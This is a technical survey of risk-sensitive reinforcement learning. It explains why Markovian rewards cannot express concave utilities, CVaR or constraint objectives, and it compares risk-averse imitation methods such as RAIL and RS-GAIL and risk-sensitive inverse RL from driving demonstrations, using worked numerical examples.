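Three actions with rewards 0, 5 and 11 illustrate the main idea of the proof. With γ = 0.9, the steps have weights 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, which add up to 10. A run that earns 5 at every step has a return of 50. Another run can reach 50 by earning 11 on some steps and 0 on the rest, as long as the steps with 11 have a total weight of 50/11, or about 4.55. Such a set of steps always exists when γ is at least 0.5, just as binary digits can produce any fraction.

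Any other reward that ranks all runs the same way must also give these two runs equal returns. If it assigns 0 to the worst action and 1 to the best, it must assign 5/11, or about 0.455, to the middle one. A designer who wanted to build in the square root would need to assign √5/√11, or about 0.674, but the two returns would then be unequal. The same argument fixes the reward of every other action.

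Skalse and Abate leave open whether the theorem needs γ to be at least 0.5, but it does need some lower limit. With γ = 0.1, rewards of 0, 1 and 2 rank all runs in the same order as rewards of 0, 1 and 3, because the first difference in reward between two runs outweighs all later ones. Yet neither return is an affine function of the other. The restriction matters little in practice because γ is usually 0.9 or more.

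Theorem 2 is about individual runs, but a policy produces a probability distribution over runs. The von Neumann–Morgenstern utility theorem, which Bowling and colleagues restate, implies that if two utility functions rank all distributions alike, one is an affine function of the other. A reward that ranked every distribution over runs as the angler does would therefore need a return that is an affine function of the angler's utility, and Theorem 2 rules that out. A particular environment offers only some of these distributions, so in some environments a reward could still rank the available ones as the angler does.

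### Exponential utility

With exponential utility, the angler would not change course after a good morning. If the angler already has y fish, the term e^(−αx) for a further catch x is multiplied by e^(−αy) whichever option the angler takes, so the better option stays the same. With α = 0.1, staying inshore is better whether the boat holds no fish or 100.

Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023) explain in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* that a planner with exponential utility does not need to keep track of past gains. Without discounting, the calculation does not depend on elapsed time either. If the best policy is then stationary and deterministic, a Markovian reward can make it optimal, so such a reward can express the task in the weaker sense.

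A reward still cannot represent the ranking of policies. Bowling and colleagues proved that a preference has a Markovian reward exactly when it satisfies the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and a fifth, temporal γ-indifference. Without discounting, the fifth axiom requires that if two runs are equally likely and one extra step will be added to the start of one of them, the person does not care which run gets it.

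Suppose the two runs yield 0 and 100 fish, and the extra step yields 5. With exponential utility and α = 0.1, adding the 5 fish to the run with 0 raises expected utility by 0.197, while adding them to the run with 100 raises it by less than 0.00001. Anyone with a concave utility function would rather add the fish to the run with fewer, which violates the axiom.

With discounting, the best policy can be non-stationary even under exponential utility. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz give an example from Jaquette (1976) in which an agent chooses between two gambles at every second step. One pays 0 or 4 with equal probability, an average of 2. The safer one pays 1 with probability 0.9 and 5 with probability 0.1, an average of 1.4. The discount factor is ½ and α is 1. The best plan is to take the safer gamble the first time and the other one every time after that. By the second choice, discounting has shrunk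 the stakes to a quarter, and exponential utility is nearly linear over small stakes, so the gamble with the higher average is better. But the state is the same at every choice, so no Markovian reward can make this plan the only best one.

### CVaR and constraints

CVaR is even further from being a reward, because it is not the average of any utility function. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) gives a small counterexample. Suppose a person judges each option by the average of its worst half of outcomes. They prefer a certain return of 0 to an even chance of −1 or 2, whose worst half averages −1. Now suppose a coin is tossed first. Heads gives a return of 2 whichever option they chose, and tails gives the return from their chosen option. The worst half of the first option still averages 0, but the second option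 now gives −1 a quarter of the time and 2 otherwise, so its worst half averages 0.5 and they prefer it. This reversal violates the independence axiom. It could not happen with an average of utilities, because heads would add the same amount to both options' averages.

Constraints cause a similar reversal. Skalse and Abate define an objective called ConSat, which has two rewards and a threshold. Policies whose expected return on the first reward is below the threshold are ranked by that return. Policies that reach the threshold are ranked above them, by their expected return on the second reward. Skalse and Abate proved that a Markovian reward can express a combination of several expected returns only if the combination is equivalent to a weighted sum of them. ConSat is not equivalent to a weighted sum, and so cannot be written as a Markovian reward, unless the threshold makes no difference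 or the two rewards already rank policies identically.

A fishing company's rules show why no weight will do. The company allows at most 1 safety breach per 100 trips on average, and otherwise wants trips to be short:

| Policy | Breaches per 100 trips | Minutes per trip |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.5 | 40 |
| Medium | 0.9 | 30 |
| Fast | 1.1 | 10 |

The company prefers Medium to Slow because both obey the limit and Medium is quicker. It also prefers Medium to Fast, which breaks the limit. If a designer replaces the limit with a penalty of w minutes for each breach per 100 trips, Medium beats Slow only if w is below 25, and beats Fast only if w is above 100. No weight meets both conditions, so training with a weighted safety penalty optimizes for a different ranking from the company's, even if some weight happens to select the right policy in one environment.

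With the same figures, the company's preferences also violate independence, as Bowling and colleagues showed with another example. If half of all trips use Slow and the rest use Medium, the averages are 0.7 breaches and 35 minutes. Replacing Medium with Fast gives 0.8 breaches and 25 minutes. Both mixtures are within the limit, so the company now prefers the one with Fast because it takes less time.

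### Demands about what remains possible

Some safety rules concern what someone could do, whether or not they do it. Skalse and Abate's main example is "you should always be able to return to the start state". For the angler, this might mean never crossing a sandbar that the tide could close. Crossing is harmless if the estuary has a second channel and a serious mistake if it doesn't, even though the state and the action may be the same in both cases.

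They call such demands *modal* and represent them by a reward with a third input, the table of transition probabilities. They prove in Theorem 3 that, in any one environment, some ordinary reward ranks policies the same way as the modal reward. But no single ordinary reward does so in every environment, unless the modal reward does not really depend on its third input.

The proof is short. For the first part, the designer inserts the known transition probabilities. This takes a lot of work, because someone has to list every state from which there is no way back. Skalse and Abate object that reinforcement learning is meant for environments that nobody has mapped in such detail. An observer inferring a reward from behaviour faces the same difficulty. If a learner considers only ordinary rewards and sees an angler refuse to cross the bar, it will attribute the refusal to a dislike of crossing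 and assume the same dislike applies in the estuary with two channels.

Skalse and Abate also sketch an algorithm. Alongside the main task, the program learns how easily it could get back to the start from each state, and it shrinks the task reward towards zero where it could not get back. They leave implementing and testing the algorithm to future work.

### Rewards for one known environment

Theorem 2 compares all conceivable sequences of states and actions, most of which are impossible in any real environment. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that this creates an exception. If an environment branches like a tree, so that only one path leads to each state, the state identifies everything that happened before it, and a designer can write any utility function as a reward.

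Suppose the angler's environment has separate states for afternoons after an empty morning and afternoons after a catch of 100. In the second state, the designer sets the reward for 5 further fish to √105 − √100 = 0.247 and the reward for 11 to √111 − √100 = 0.536. Going offshore then has an average reward of 0.268, which correctly makes it better than staying inshore for 0.247. But if good mornings later yield only 8 fish, going offshore still has the higher average reward, even though the angler should now stay inshore because √13 = 3.606 is more than ½(√19 + √8) = 3.594.

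### Recording past gains in the state

A more general remedy is to include the running total of rewards in the state. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) traces this idea to Bäuerle and Ott, who used it for CVaR in 2011, and cites its extension to general utility functions in 2014. If y is the total so far and a step adds r, the new reward for that step is U(y + r) − U(y). The new rewards along a run add up to the utility of the final total, minus a constant, so maximising their expected sum also maximises expected utility. The new reward is Markovian in the enlarged state.

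With discounting, the state generally also has to record the current discount, since a fish caught later counts for less. For exponential utility, it only has to record the discount. For CVaR, once the threshold is fixed, the formula from the first section is the average of a function of the run's cost, so a planner can solve the problem for each threshold and keep the best result.

An agent that sees its total reward so far can also satisfy stricter constraints. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a task with one state, where the agent either earns 1 and continues or earns 0 and stops. The agent should maximize its return without exceeding 1. If this limit applies only to the expected return, an agent that continues with probability ½ at each step meets it exactly, but its return exceeds 1 on a quarter of its runs. An agent that sees its total can get a return of exactly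 1 on every run by stopping after it earns 1.

Adding the total reward so far to the state enlarges the state space. Lazzati and Metelli note that the number of possible totals can grow exponentially with the length of the task. With two possible rewards at each of 30 steps, there can be about a billion totals. Rounding the rewards greatly reduces this number. For 100 states, 30 steps and rewards between 0 and 1 rounded to the nearest 0.01, about 300,000 combinations of state and total are enough.

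Lazzati and Metelli also identify a worse obstacle for IRL, which is that the learner cannot compute the running total because it does not know the reward. It would instead have to put the entire sequence of past states and actions into the state, which makes the state space extremely large. Adding the running total to the state therefore suits a designer who knows what is being accumulated, or a learner that knows the task reward and only has to infer the attitude to risk.

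### Optimising risk directly

A program can be risk-averse without a Markovian reward if it learns the whole distribution of returns and applies the risk criterion to it when choosing actions. Ávila Pires and colleagues built an agent called DηN that does this. Its neural network takes the state and the running total of rewards and estimates the distribution of the future return. The agent then picks the action with the highest expected utility of the final total. They tested it in small grid worlds and in the Atari game Pong, where a single trained agent could reach various final scores on request.

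They also proved that working with distributions can achieve more than redesigning the reward. Even with the running total in the state, no reward can represent a criterion that isn't an expected utility. One such criterion is that the return must never be negative, with any chance of a negative return equally unacceptable, however small. Their planning method can still optimise this criterion on undiscounted tasks of limited length.

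Exponential utility is popular in this field because it is convenient. *Entropic risk* is exponential utility converted back into units of reward. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) explains that at least one policy that is optimal for entropic risk from the start of a task is also optimal for every later part of it. Other risk measures generally lack this property.

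Some algorithms, including the one in *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026), apply entropic risk at each step. This restores a stationary policy under discounting, but it changes the criterion. In Jaquette's example, the optimal policy under the step-by-step criterion takes the safer gamble every time, whereas the optimal policy under exponential utility of the total takes it only once. A designer who picks the step-by-step version for convenience should check that it matches the attitude to risk they intended.

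### What a learner infers from a risk-averse demonstrator

Suppose a standard IRL method is given demonstrations of the square-root angler staying inshore on days with one trip and no earlier catch. As with the courier, the method can fit this choice with a penalty, here at least 0.5 for going offshore.

The angler then moves to a bay where going offshore yields 19 fish or none. The angler still stays inshore, because ½√19 = 2.179 is less than 2.236. To predict this, a learner needs a penalty of at least 4.5 for going offshore. With that penalty, it would turn down a certain 9 fish offshore, which the angler would accept.

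A more flexible learner could attach a reward to each size of catch, such as 2.236 for 5 fish and 3.317 for 11. This reproduces the angler's attitude to risk on any single trip. But suppose the angler makes 100 trips and cares about the square root of the total catch. Going offshore every time has an expected utility of about 23.4, compared with √500 = 22.4 for staying inshore, so the angler prefers to go offshore. The learner instead adds up 100 separate square roots, which gives an expected total of 166 for offshore and 224 for inshore, so it always stays inshore.

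Unlike the ambiguity in the previous section, this problem arises because the demonstrator's objective is not among the candidate rewards. Skalse and Abate conclude that most reward-learning methods are misspecified for such demonstrators, but leave open how much is lost by using the nearest Markovian reward. Lazzati and Metelli show that the loss can be substantial by constructing a task with rewards of at most 1 per step, in which the best policy that ignores past gains falls 0.5 short of the optimum.

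Demonstrations from several environments can at least reveal the error. If the angler refuses the 19-or-nothing gamble but accepts a certain 9 fish offshore, the penalty must be at least 4.5 to explain the refusal and at most 4 to explain the acceptance. The feasible set is therefore empty, which is evidence that the angler's choices reflect an attitude to risk instead of a dislike of the open sea.

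## Imitating a demonstrator's worst outcomes as well as the average

Since a reward usually cannot represent an attitude to risk, a learner might do better to copy the demonstrator's spread of outcomes without inferring a reward. GAIL already avoids inferring a reward by training a policy against a classifier. RAIL and RS-GAIL add CVaR to GAIL, but both have to identify which runs went badly without knowing the demonstrator's costs.

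### How a close copy can have much worse bad runs

Suppose every run by the demonstrator has a cost of 0. A learner also has a cost of 0 on 95 runs in 100, but on the other 5 it makes a mistake that raises the cost to 20. Their average costs differ by only 1 over all runs, but by 20 over the worst 5% of runs.

Lacotte and colleagues generalised this in the theorem quoted in the first section for the worst tenth. They measured the gap between two occupancy measures by the Wasserstein distance, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the probability moved times the distance it moves. They considered every cost function whose value changes by no more than the distance between state-action pairs. If the occupancy measures lie within δ of each other, the largest possible gap in CVaR is at least δ/α, which is 20δ for the worst twentieth of runs.

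The proof first shows that if two distributions over whole runs are within δ of each other, the corresponding occupancy measures are too. It then applies a known result that CVaR can magnify a difference between distributions by a factor of 1/α. The resulting bound describes the worst case over all environments, policies and permitted costs, so a particular GAIL learner may still perform well in the tail.

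If the demonstrator's choices depend on the past, a learner can match the occupancy measure exactly and still do worse in its worst runs. *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) shows this with a task like the one from Bowling and colleagues. The demonstrator receives a random award of 0 or 1, with equal probability, and adds 1 only if the award was 0, so it always ends with 1. A learner that sees only the current state can match the occupancy measure by adding 1 half the time, but it then earns nothing in a quarter of its runs.

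### RAIL: penalising the learner's least convincing runs

Santara, Naik and colleagues (2017), in *RAIL*, compared the costs of 250 runs by the demonstrator with those of 250 runs by a GAIL learner on two simulated robots, the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged Humanoid. GAIL's costs had heavier tails than the demonstrator's on both robots. They suggested that these high-cost runs could correspond to catastrophic failures in uses such as surgery or driving.

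Their method, risk-averse imitation learning (RAIL), adds one term to GAIL's objective. The classifier D tries to maximise the following quantity, and the policy π tries to minimise it:

E_π[log D] + E_E[log(1 − D)] − H(π) + λ · CVaR(C_D)

The first two terms come from GAIL, which trains a classifier and a policy against each other. E_π averages over the learner's state-action pairs and E_E over the demonstrator's. H(π) is the entropy bonus. C_D is the total cost of one of the learner's runs, with each step's cost given by the classifier, and λ is the weight on the worst tenth of runs. Santara and colleagues chose λ separately for each task, between 0.25 and 0.75.

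C_D is a substitute for the unknown cost. It is higher for steps that the classifier rates as more likely to have come from the learner, so a "bad" run in training is one that looks unlike the demonstrator's. C_D may therefore be high for a harmless run or low for one that ends badly.

After training, Santara and colleagues measured the true costs, which are often negative because they are rewards with the sign reversed. RAIL had a lower CVaR than GAIL on all five tasks. On Humanoid, the CVaR was −4,640 for RAIL, −1,299 for GAIL and −4,591 for the demonstrator. On Hopper, it was −3,728 for RAIL, −1,348 for GAIL and −2,675 for the demonstrator. RAIL also had a lower CVaR than the demonstrator on Walker, a simulated two-legged robot, but not on the other two tasks.

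These figures are uncertain because each comes from 50 runs, so the worst tenth contains about five, and the paper gives no error bars. On Hopper, the demonstrator's value at risk was −3,755, slightly better than RAIL's −3,746, but the demonstrator's CVaR was over 1,000 worse. Two bad runs out of 50 would be enough to explain that difference. On Walker, even plain GAIL had a better CVaR than the demonstrator, which does not fit the general pattern of GAIL having heavier tails.

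### RS-GAIL: comparing one tail with another

Lacotte and colleagues began with an explicit goal for their method, risk-sensitive GAIL (RS-GAIL). The learner should minimise its average cost, subject to a CVaR no worse than the demonstrator's:

minimise E[C^π] subject to CVaR(C^π) ≤ CVaR(C^E)

Here C^π and C^E are the costs of a run by the learner and by the demonstrator. Suppose the courier from the first section takes the ring road, which always costs 2.5. The limit on the learner's CVaR is then 2.5, so the learner may not take the bridge, which costs 2 on average but has a CVaR of 11 over the worst tenth of trips. If the courier takes the bridge instead, the limit becomes 11 and the learner may take it too.

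The next step turns the limit into a penalty with a multiplier λ, giving

E[C^π] − E[C^E] + λ · (CVaR(C^π) − CVaR(C^E)).

The method chooses λ to maximize this quantity, while the learner tries to minimize it. If the learner exceeds the limit, increasing λ raises the penalty without bound, so the learner has to respect the limit.

But the learner doesn't know the cost of a blocked bridge, so the opponent also chooses the cost function, picking the candidate under which the learner does worst relative to the demonstrator. If the learner does no worse than the demonstrator under every candidate, it does no worse under the true cost function, which is one of them.

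To make this solvable, Lacotte and colleagues choose λ before the policy and try a few fixed values. This weakens the original limit, because a learner with a fixed penalty can accept a worse tail in exchange for a lower average. With λ = 0.05 and the courier's true costs, taking the bridge when the courier took the ring road changes the objective by −0.5 + 0.05 × 8.5 = −0.075, a slight improvement. The learner still has a reason to avoid the bridge, because the opponent can choose costs that penalize anything the demonstrator didn't do. The protection therefore depends on copying the demonstrator.

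The objective also includes GAIL's entropy bonus and a penalty on some candidate costs, which keeps the opponent from fitting chance patterns in a small set of demonstrations.

### Matching sets of occupancy measures

The remaining step removes the search over cost functions, as Ho and Ermon did for GAIL. It uses the fact that CVaR is the largest average cost that reweighting the runs can produce, provided the weights average 1 and none exceeds 1/α.

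On the bridge, 5% of trips meet a blockage. With α = 0.1, the largest allowed weight is 10, and giving blocked trips this weight raises their share to 50%. The average cost is then 0.5 × 21 + 0.5 × 1 = 11, which is the CVaR. This reweighting also raises the occupancy of "wait on the blocked bridge" from 0.05 to 0.5, and other allowed weights give any value from 0 to 0.5. The RS-GAIL objective includes the mean as well as CVaR, so it blends these values with the original occupancy. With λ = 0.5, the range narrows to about 0.03 to 0.2.

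Each policy therefore has a set of reweighted occupancy measures instead of one. Lacotte and colleagues proved that, under the worst candidate cost, the learner's loss is the largest distance from any reweighting of the learner's runs to the closest reweighting of the demonstrator's. The distance is either the Jensen–Shannon divergence, as in GAIL, or the Wasserstein distance, depending on the penalty placed on candidate costs. When λ is 0, each set has a single member and the method reduces to GAIL.

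During training, the algorithm ranks the runs by the classifier's current costs and gives extra weight to the worst fraction α of the learner's runs and of the demonstrator's. With α = 0.3 and λ = 0.5, a run in this tail counts about 2.7 times as much as a run outside it. If λ is 0.05 instead, it counts about 1.2 times as much, which is close to ordinary GAIL.

### The dispute over RAIL

Written in the same terms, RAIL reweights the learner's runs but not the demonstrator's. Lacotte and colleagues object that it compares the learner's worst outcomes with the demonstrator's average, and so does not account for the demonstrator's risk.

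This matters when the demonstrator is willing to take risks. Suppose the courier takes the bridge and the learner copies the courier perfectly. RS-GAIL compares the learner's CVaR of 11 with the courier's CVaR of 11, so there is no gap. RAIL compares the learner's CVaR of 11 with the courier's mean of 2, which leaves a gap of 9 that better copying cannot close. Under the courier's true costs, RAIL's comparison would favour the ring road. The learner would then be safer than the courier but would no longer be imitating the courier's choice.

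Santara and colleagues might not regard this as a fault, since they aimed to reduce tail risk "irrespective of the expert's risk preferences". RAIL makes more sense as a way to add caution than to learn how cautious the demonstrator is. But the caution applies to the classifier's costs, which may have little to do with real danger.

The other two criticisms concern the evidence and the algorithm. Lacotte and colleagues ran what appears to be the same GAIL code and did not see the poor tails that motivated RAIL. They were not surprised, because the simulated robots are deterministic and the only randomness comes from the policy. The bad runs in RAIL's experiments were therefore probably failures of imitation, such as a robot falling over, and had little to do with risks the demonstrator had weighed. Making GAIL's training more stable might also have removed them.

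They also thought one of RAIL's published gradients was wrong. It gives a single number that depends on a run's length, when it should show how changing the cost of each state-action pair affects the run. They corrected this in their version of RAIL, so their experiments do not test the exact algorithm Santara and colleagues published.

### What RS-GAIL achieved

Lacotte and colleagues added noise to four standard tasks because a deterministic task offers little risk to imitate. In CartPole, where the learner balances a pole by pushing a cart left or right, they kept pushes in one direction reliable but made a fifth of the pushes in the other apply between zero and eight times the normal force. In Pendulum, they sometimes multiplied the turning force by a random amount. For both tasks, an algorithm that optimises CVaR produced the demonstrator.

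Each method received 100 demonstrations. The tail was the worst 30% of runs (α = 0.3). After the main training, the researchers trained for 100 more steps, tested the policy from each step on 300 runs, and averaged the results. They repeated this with 10 random seeds. The table gives the average CVaR cost, where lower is better, with 95% confidence intervals. The RS-GAIL results are for its Jensen–Shannon version.

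| Task | GAIL | RAIL | RS-GAIL | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | −109 ± 36 | −163 ± 19 | −208 ± 17 | −294 |
| Pendulum | 1,495 ± 46 | 1,527 ± 56 | 1,419 ± 58 | 401 |
| Hopper | −4,913 ± 231 | −5,141 ± 215 | −5,202 ± 222 | −5,590 |
| Walker | −5,341 ± 352 | −6,012 ± 215 | −6,111 ± 202 | −6,440 |

The best evidence for RS-GAIL comes from CartPole. RS-GAIL's average cost there was −319, close to GAIL's −296 and the demonstrator's −333, but its CVaR was a little over halfway from GAIL's to the demonstrator's. Most of this improvement would not have shown up if only the averages had been compared.

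On Pendulum, all three learners had a CVaR much closer to that of a random policy (1,812) than to the demonstrator's. Their intervals overlap. Since the learners had not mastered the basic task, the Pendulum results are little evidence of whether they could copy an attitude to risk.

RS-GAIL had the best CVaR on Hopper and Walker too, but its intervals overlap with RAIL's on both. On Hopper, RAIL did very slightly better than RS-GAIL on the combination of mean and CVaR that RS-GAIL is designed to minimise. λ was only 0.05 on these two tasks, so the extra weight on the tail could not easily have explained large differences from GAIL.

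The researchers also made Hopper and Walker risky in a problematic way. They trained the demonstrator on the ordinary, noiseless task, then multiplied the cost of each step by a random factor that was larger in places the demonstrator rarely visited. The demonstrator therefore could not weigh these risks, and any learner that stayed close to it would avoid the noise. Costs in these tasks are also mostly negative, so the formula as written makes the rarely visited places more rewarding as well as more variable. It is therefore doubtful that those places were dangerous.

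Lacotte and colleagues also reported the average of each method's 10 best policies out of the last 100. On CartPole, the CVaR was then −258 for GAIL, −229 for RAIL and −278 for RS-GAIL. GAIL's deficit against RS-GAIL fell from 99 to 20, which suggests that much of RS-GAIL's advantage came from steadier training. GAIL's training produced policies with good tails but did not keep them. But the researchers picked the 10 best using the true cost, which a real imitator would not have, so the averages over all 100 are the fairer test.

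The Wasserstein version did less well. On CartPole its CVaR was −59, compared with −30 for a Wasserstein form of GAIL. Lacotte and colleagues suspected that this version's limits on the classifier's weights kept a small network from representing a useful cost function.

### Why tails need so much data

Lacotte and colleagues used 100 demonstrations, where Ho and Ermon had used between 1 and 20. They explained that estimating tails takes more data. Only the runs in the tail help to estimate its average, so 100 runs provide 30 useful ones when α is 0.3, but only one when α is 0.01.

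After 100 trips across the bridge, the estimated mean cost has a standard error of about 0.44, while the estimated CVaR over the worst tenth has a standard error of about 4.4, on a true value of 11. Reducing the CVaR error to about 0.44 would take 10,000 trips. Lazzati and Metelli show more generally that if two distributions of returns are within ε of each other in Wasserstein distance, their CVaRs are within ε/α. Because ε shrinks only with the square root of the number of demonstrations, halving α quadruples the number needed for the same guarantee.

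The same shortage affects the learner's own training. The standard method for optimising CVaR samples a batch of runs, discards all but the worst share α, and adjusts the policy to improve those. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) describes two consequences besides the wasted runs. The learner cannot learn from its good runs, which researchers call "blindness to success". It may also receive no signal, because the method weights each bad run by how much worse it is than the tail's threshold. If α is 0.04, every trip in the bridge's tail costs exactly 21, which is also the threshold, so all the weights are zero. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024) identifies the same problem early in training, when a learner acting at random in a maze does equally badly on many runs.

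This was a serious problem in a driving experiment in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), where a car followed an erratic driver. The driver made 20 random choices in each 30-second run, with a 0.2% chance of braking hard each time, so about 4% of runs contained an emergency stop. The standard CVaR method failed to learn a reasonable policy, and even its CVaR was worse than that of a learner that ignored risk. A method that made turns and emergency stops more common in training cut the CVaR cost by 28% compared with the baselines. The policy it learned kept a longer distance from the car in front.

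That remedy requires a simulator that can make the rare event happen more often. Other remedies make better use of ordinary runs. *Return Capping* (2025) keeps every run but treats any return above a threshold as equal to the threshold. This leaves the CVaR problem unchanged if the threshold is set correctly. Luo and Delage note that CVaR is the average of the quantiles in the tail, and they add a term that learns those quantiles from all the runs.

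Better algorithms can help only up to a point. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2025) studies a related criterion that applies CVaR at every step. Its bounds on the number of samples grow without limit as α approaches 0. If only the worst possible path counts, the number needed is inversely proportional to the probability of the rarest transition.

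RS-GAIL has to estimate both the learner's tail and the demonstrator's, and all these improvements help only with the learner's. The simulator can keep generating runs for the learner, but the demonstrator's tail has to be estimated from the 100 recorded runs. If those runs misrepresent it, a more efficient learner will match an incorrect estimate more closely.

### Later comparisons

*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) compared its method, PG-BROIL, with baselines including RAIL. PG-BROIL hedges across many candidate rewards. In one test, a simulated robot had to collect rubbish without entering a grey border. RAIL spent an average of 2.2 steps per run in the border and collected 1.1 pieces, compared with 3.7 steps and 2.2 pieces for GAIL. PG-BROIL spent 0.1 steps there and collected 8.4 pieces. In a second test, a robot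 arm spent about 5 of its 200 steps at the target with either GAIL or RAIL, and 102 with PG-BROIL.

Javed and colleagues explain that RAIL guards against randomness in the environment under a single learned cost, whereas these tests involved uncertainty about the reward itself. RAIL also received less information. In the rubbish test, it was given only the better run from each of three pairs, while PG-BROIL learned from people's preferences between the runs and was given the features that might matter. The results show that RAIL does not handle reward uncertainty, which it was not designed to do, but they provide little evidence about how well it reproduces a demonstrator's worst outcomes when demonstrations are plentiful.

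The comparison did not include RS-GAIL. Lazzati and Metelli criticise both methods but did not run either. They argue that the mean and one CVaR capture only a narrow part of an attitude to risk, since return distributions that agree on both can otherwise differ. They propose matching the whole distribution of returns. They also object that both methods produce policies that ignore past gains, although a demonstrator who cares about the tail of the total return may well take those gains into account.

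### What matching cannot do

Matching gives the learner no reason to be safer than the demonstrator. Leaving aside the entropy bonus and the penalty on costs, the learner's loss in RS-GAIL cannot fall below zero, because the opponent can always assign zero cost to everything. A perfect copy of the demonstrator already achieves a loss of zero. In *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) make a related point in defence of their own approach, which can produce policies safer than the demonstrations because it does not match the demonstrator's risk.

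A designer who wants more safety must specify what counts as unsafe. *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) adds a penalty that applies only when the CVaR of a specified safety constraint exceeds its limit. Otherwise, the learner only imitates. The limit still applies even if the demonstrations came from calmer conditions and the same behavior would exceed it in the new ones.

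RS-GAIL also does not infer how risk-averse the demonstrator is. The user has to choose α and λ before training, whereas the methods in the next section try to infer the risk measure.

Matching also cannot recover bad outcomes that the sample does not contain. If the learner crashes while practising, the classifier will penalise the crash because the demonstrator never did anything like it, but it could penalise a harmless detour just as heavily for the same reason.

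## Inferring drivers' attitudes to risk

In *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models* (2017), Majumdar, Singh and colleagues tried to infer people's attitudes to risk from how they drove behind an erratic car. In *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (2017), Singh, Lacotte and colleagues extended the method to drivers who plan further ahead. Both papers assume that the driver judges uncertain costs by a coherent risk measure, such as the mean or CVaR, but the learner does not need to know which measure the driver uses.

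In a simple example, a driver keeps a gap of u car lengths, between 0 and 10, behind a car that brakes 10% of the time. If the leading car keeps its speed, the penalty is u², because the driver wants to stay close. If it brakes, the penalty is (10 − u)², because a short gap is dangerous. A risk-neutral driver who knows the probability of braking minimises the expected penalty, 0.9u² + 0.1(10 − u)², by keeping a gap of 1 car length.

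### Caution as a set of probabilities

By a theorem from mathematical finance, every coherent risk measure equals the highest expected cost over some set of probability distributions, called the *risk envelope*. A cautious driver acts as if any distribution in the envelope could be the true one, and prepares for the worst of them. For example, the reweighted runs in the previous section made up the envelope for CVaR.

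With two outcomes, a distribution is just the probability of braking, and the envelope is an interval on the line from 0% to 100%:

| Attitude | Probabilities of braking in the envelope | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 10% only | 1 |
| CVaR over the worst third | 0% to 30% | 3 |
| Worst case | 0% to 100% | 5 |

With three outcomes, the line becomes a triangle. Each corner represents certainty about one outcome, and each point inside represents a mixture. Risk neutrality is a single point, worst-case caution is the whole triangle, and other attitudes are smaller regions within it. Both papers assume these regions have straight sides.

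An envelope can also represent doubt about the odds. Singh and colleagues illustrate this with the Ellsberg paradox. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 balls in an unknown mix. People who can win $10 by drawing red prefer the first urn, and they still prefer it when black wins instead. No single belief about the second urn explains both choices, but an envelope in which the chance of drawing red ranges from 0% to 100% does, because the worst-case chance of winning from that urn is then zero for either colour.

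### What a single choice rules out

Suppose the learner knows the costs and sees the driver keep a gap of u = 3. If q is the probability of braking, the slope of the expected cost is 2(1 − q)u − 2q(10 − u). Some worst-case distribution in the envelope must make this slope zero at u = 3, and only q = 0.3 does so. The expected cost is then 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 49 = 21. Since this is the worst case, every q in the envelope must satisfy the linear inequality 9(1 − q) + 49q ≤ 21, or q ≤ 0.3.

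The learner can infer the top of the interval from this choice but not the bottom, because an envelope from 0% to 30% and an envelope containing only 30% both lead to a gap of 3. To find the bottom, the learner needs a situation where the driver would be worse off if the leading car did *not* brake.

With more outcomes, a choice usually gives a looser limit. Suppose the leading car may also accelerate, and a gap of u has cost (u − 2)² if it keeps its speed, u² if it accelerates and (10 − u)² if it brakes. The driver keeps a gap of 4, so the three costs are 4, 16 and 36. Many distributions now make the slope of the expected cost zero at this gap, ranging from 25% braking and 75% steady speed to 40% braking and 60% acceleration. A linear program finds the one with the highest expected cost, which is 24, and the learner discards every distribution that gives a gap of 4 an expected cost above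 24. On the triangle, the boundary is a straight line across the braking corner, from 40% braking on the side shared with acceleration to 62.5% on the side shared with steady speed.

The learner starts with the whole triangle and makes one such cut for each observed choice. If the driver's choices are optimal and the costs are right, the true envelope lies inside what remains. Singh and colleagues also proved that the learner's predictions converge to the driver's actions, given unlimited demonstrations that cover the range of situations densely. The proof requires every cost to be strictly convex in the action, as in the example. Even then, the learner may recover a different envelope that leads to the same actions. In a simulation with three outcomes, about 20 demonstrations brought the estimate close to the true envelope.

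The learner starts by assuming worst-case caution, so it overestimates the driver's caution when demonstrations are uninformative. In the two-outcome example, observing a gap of 5 rules out nothing because both outcomes then have a cost of 25. The learner also never restores what it has ruled out, as Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge. If a driver who normally keeps a gap of 3 once drifts to a gap of 1, the learner lowers the top of the interval to 10% and predicts a gap of 1 from then on.

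### Learning the cost as well

Usually the learner does not know the driver's costs either. Singh and colleagues then write the cost as a weighted sum of known features, such as distance and changes in acceleration. The inequalities now contain products of unknown probabilities and unknown weights. Treating each product as a single variable makes the inequalities linear again, and the learner can still make cuts and predict actions, though conservatively.

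The method is not guaranteed to recover the weights and the envelope separately, because the linear program does not require all the products to come from one list of probabilities and one list of weights. Singh and colleagues suggest checking whether the solutions nearly factorise in this way and whether they agree on the weights. In a simulation with three features and 200 demonstrations, the estimated weights clustered near the true ones.

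Sometimes behaviour reveals only the product of an outcome's probability and the weight a driver gives its cost. A risk-neutral driver who knows there is a 10% chance of braking, but gives the cost of that outcome 3.86 times its normal weight, also keeps a gap of 3. Features that matter under several outcomes can help separate probability from weight, because the same weight has to fit all of those outcomes.

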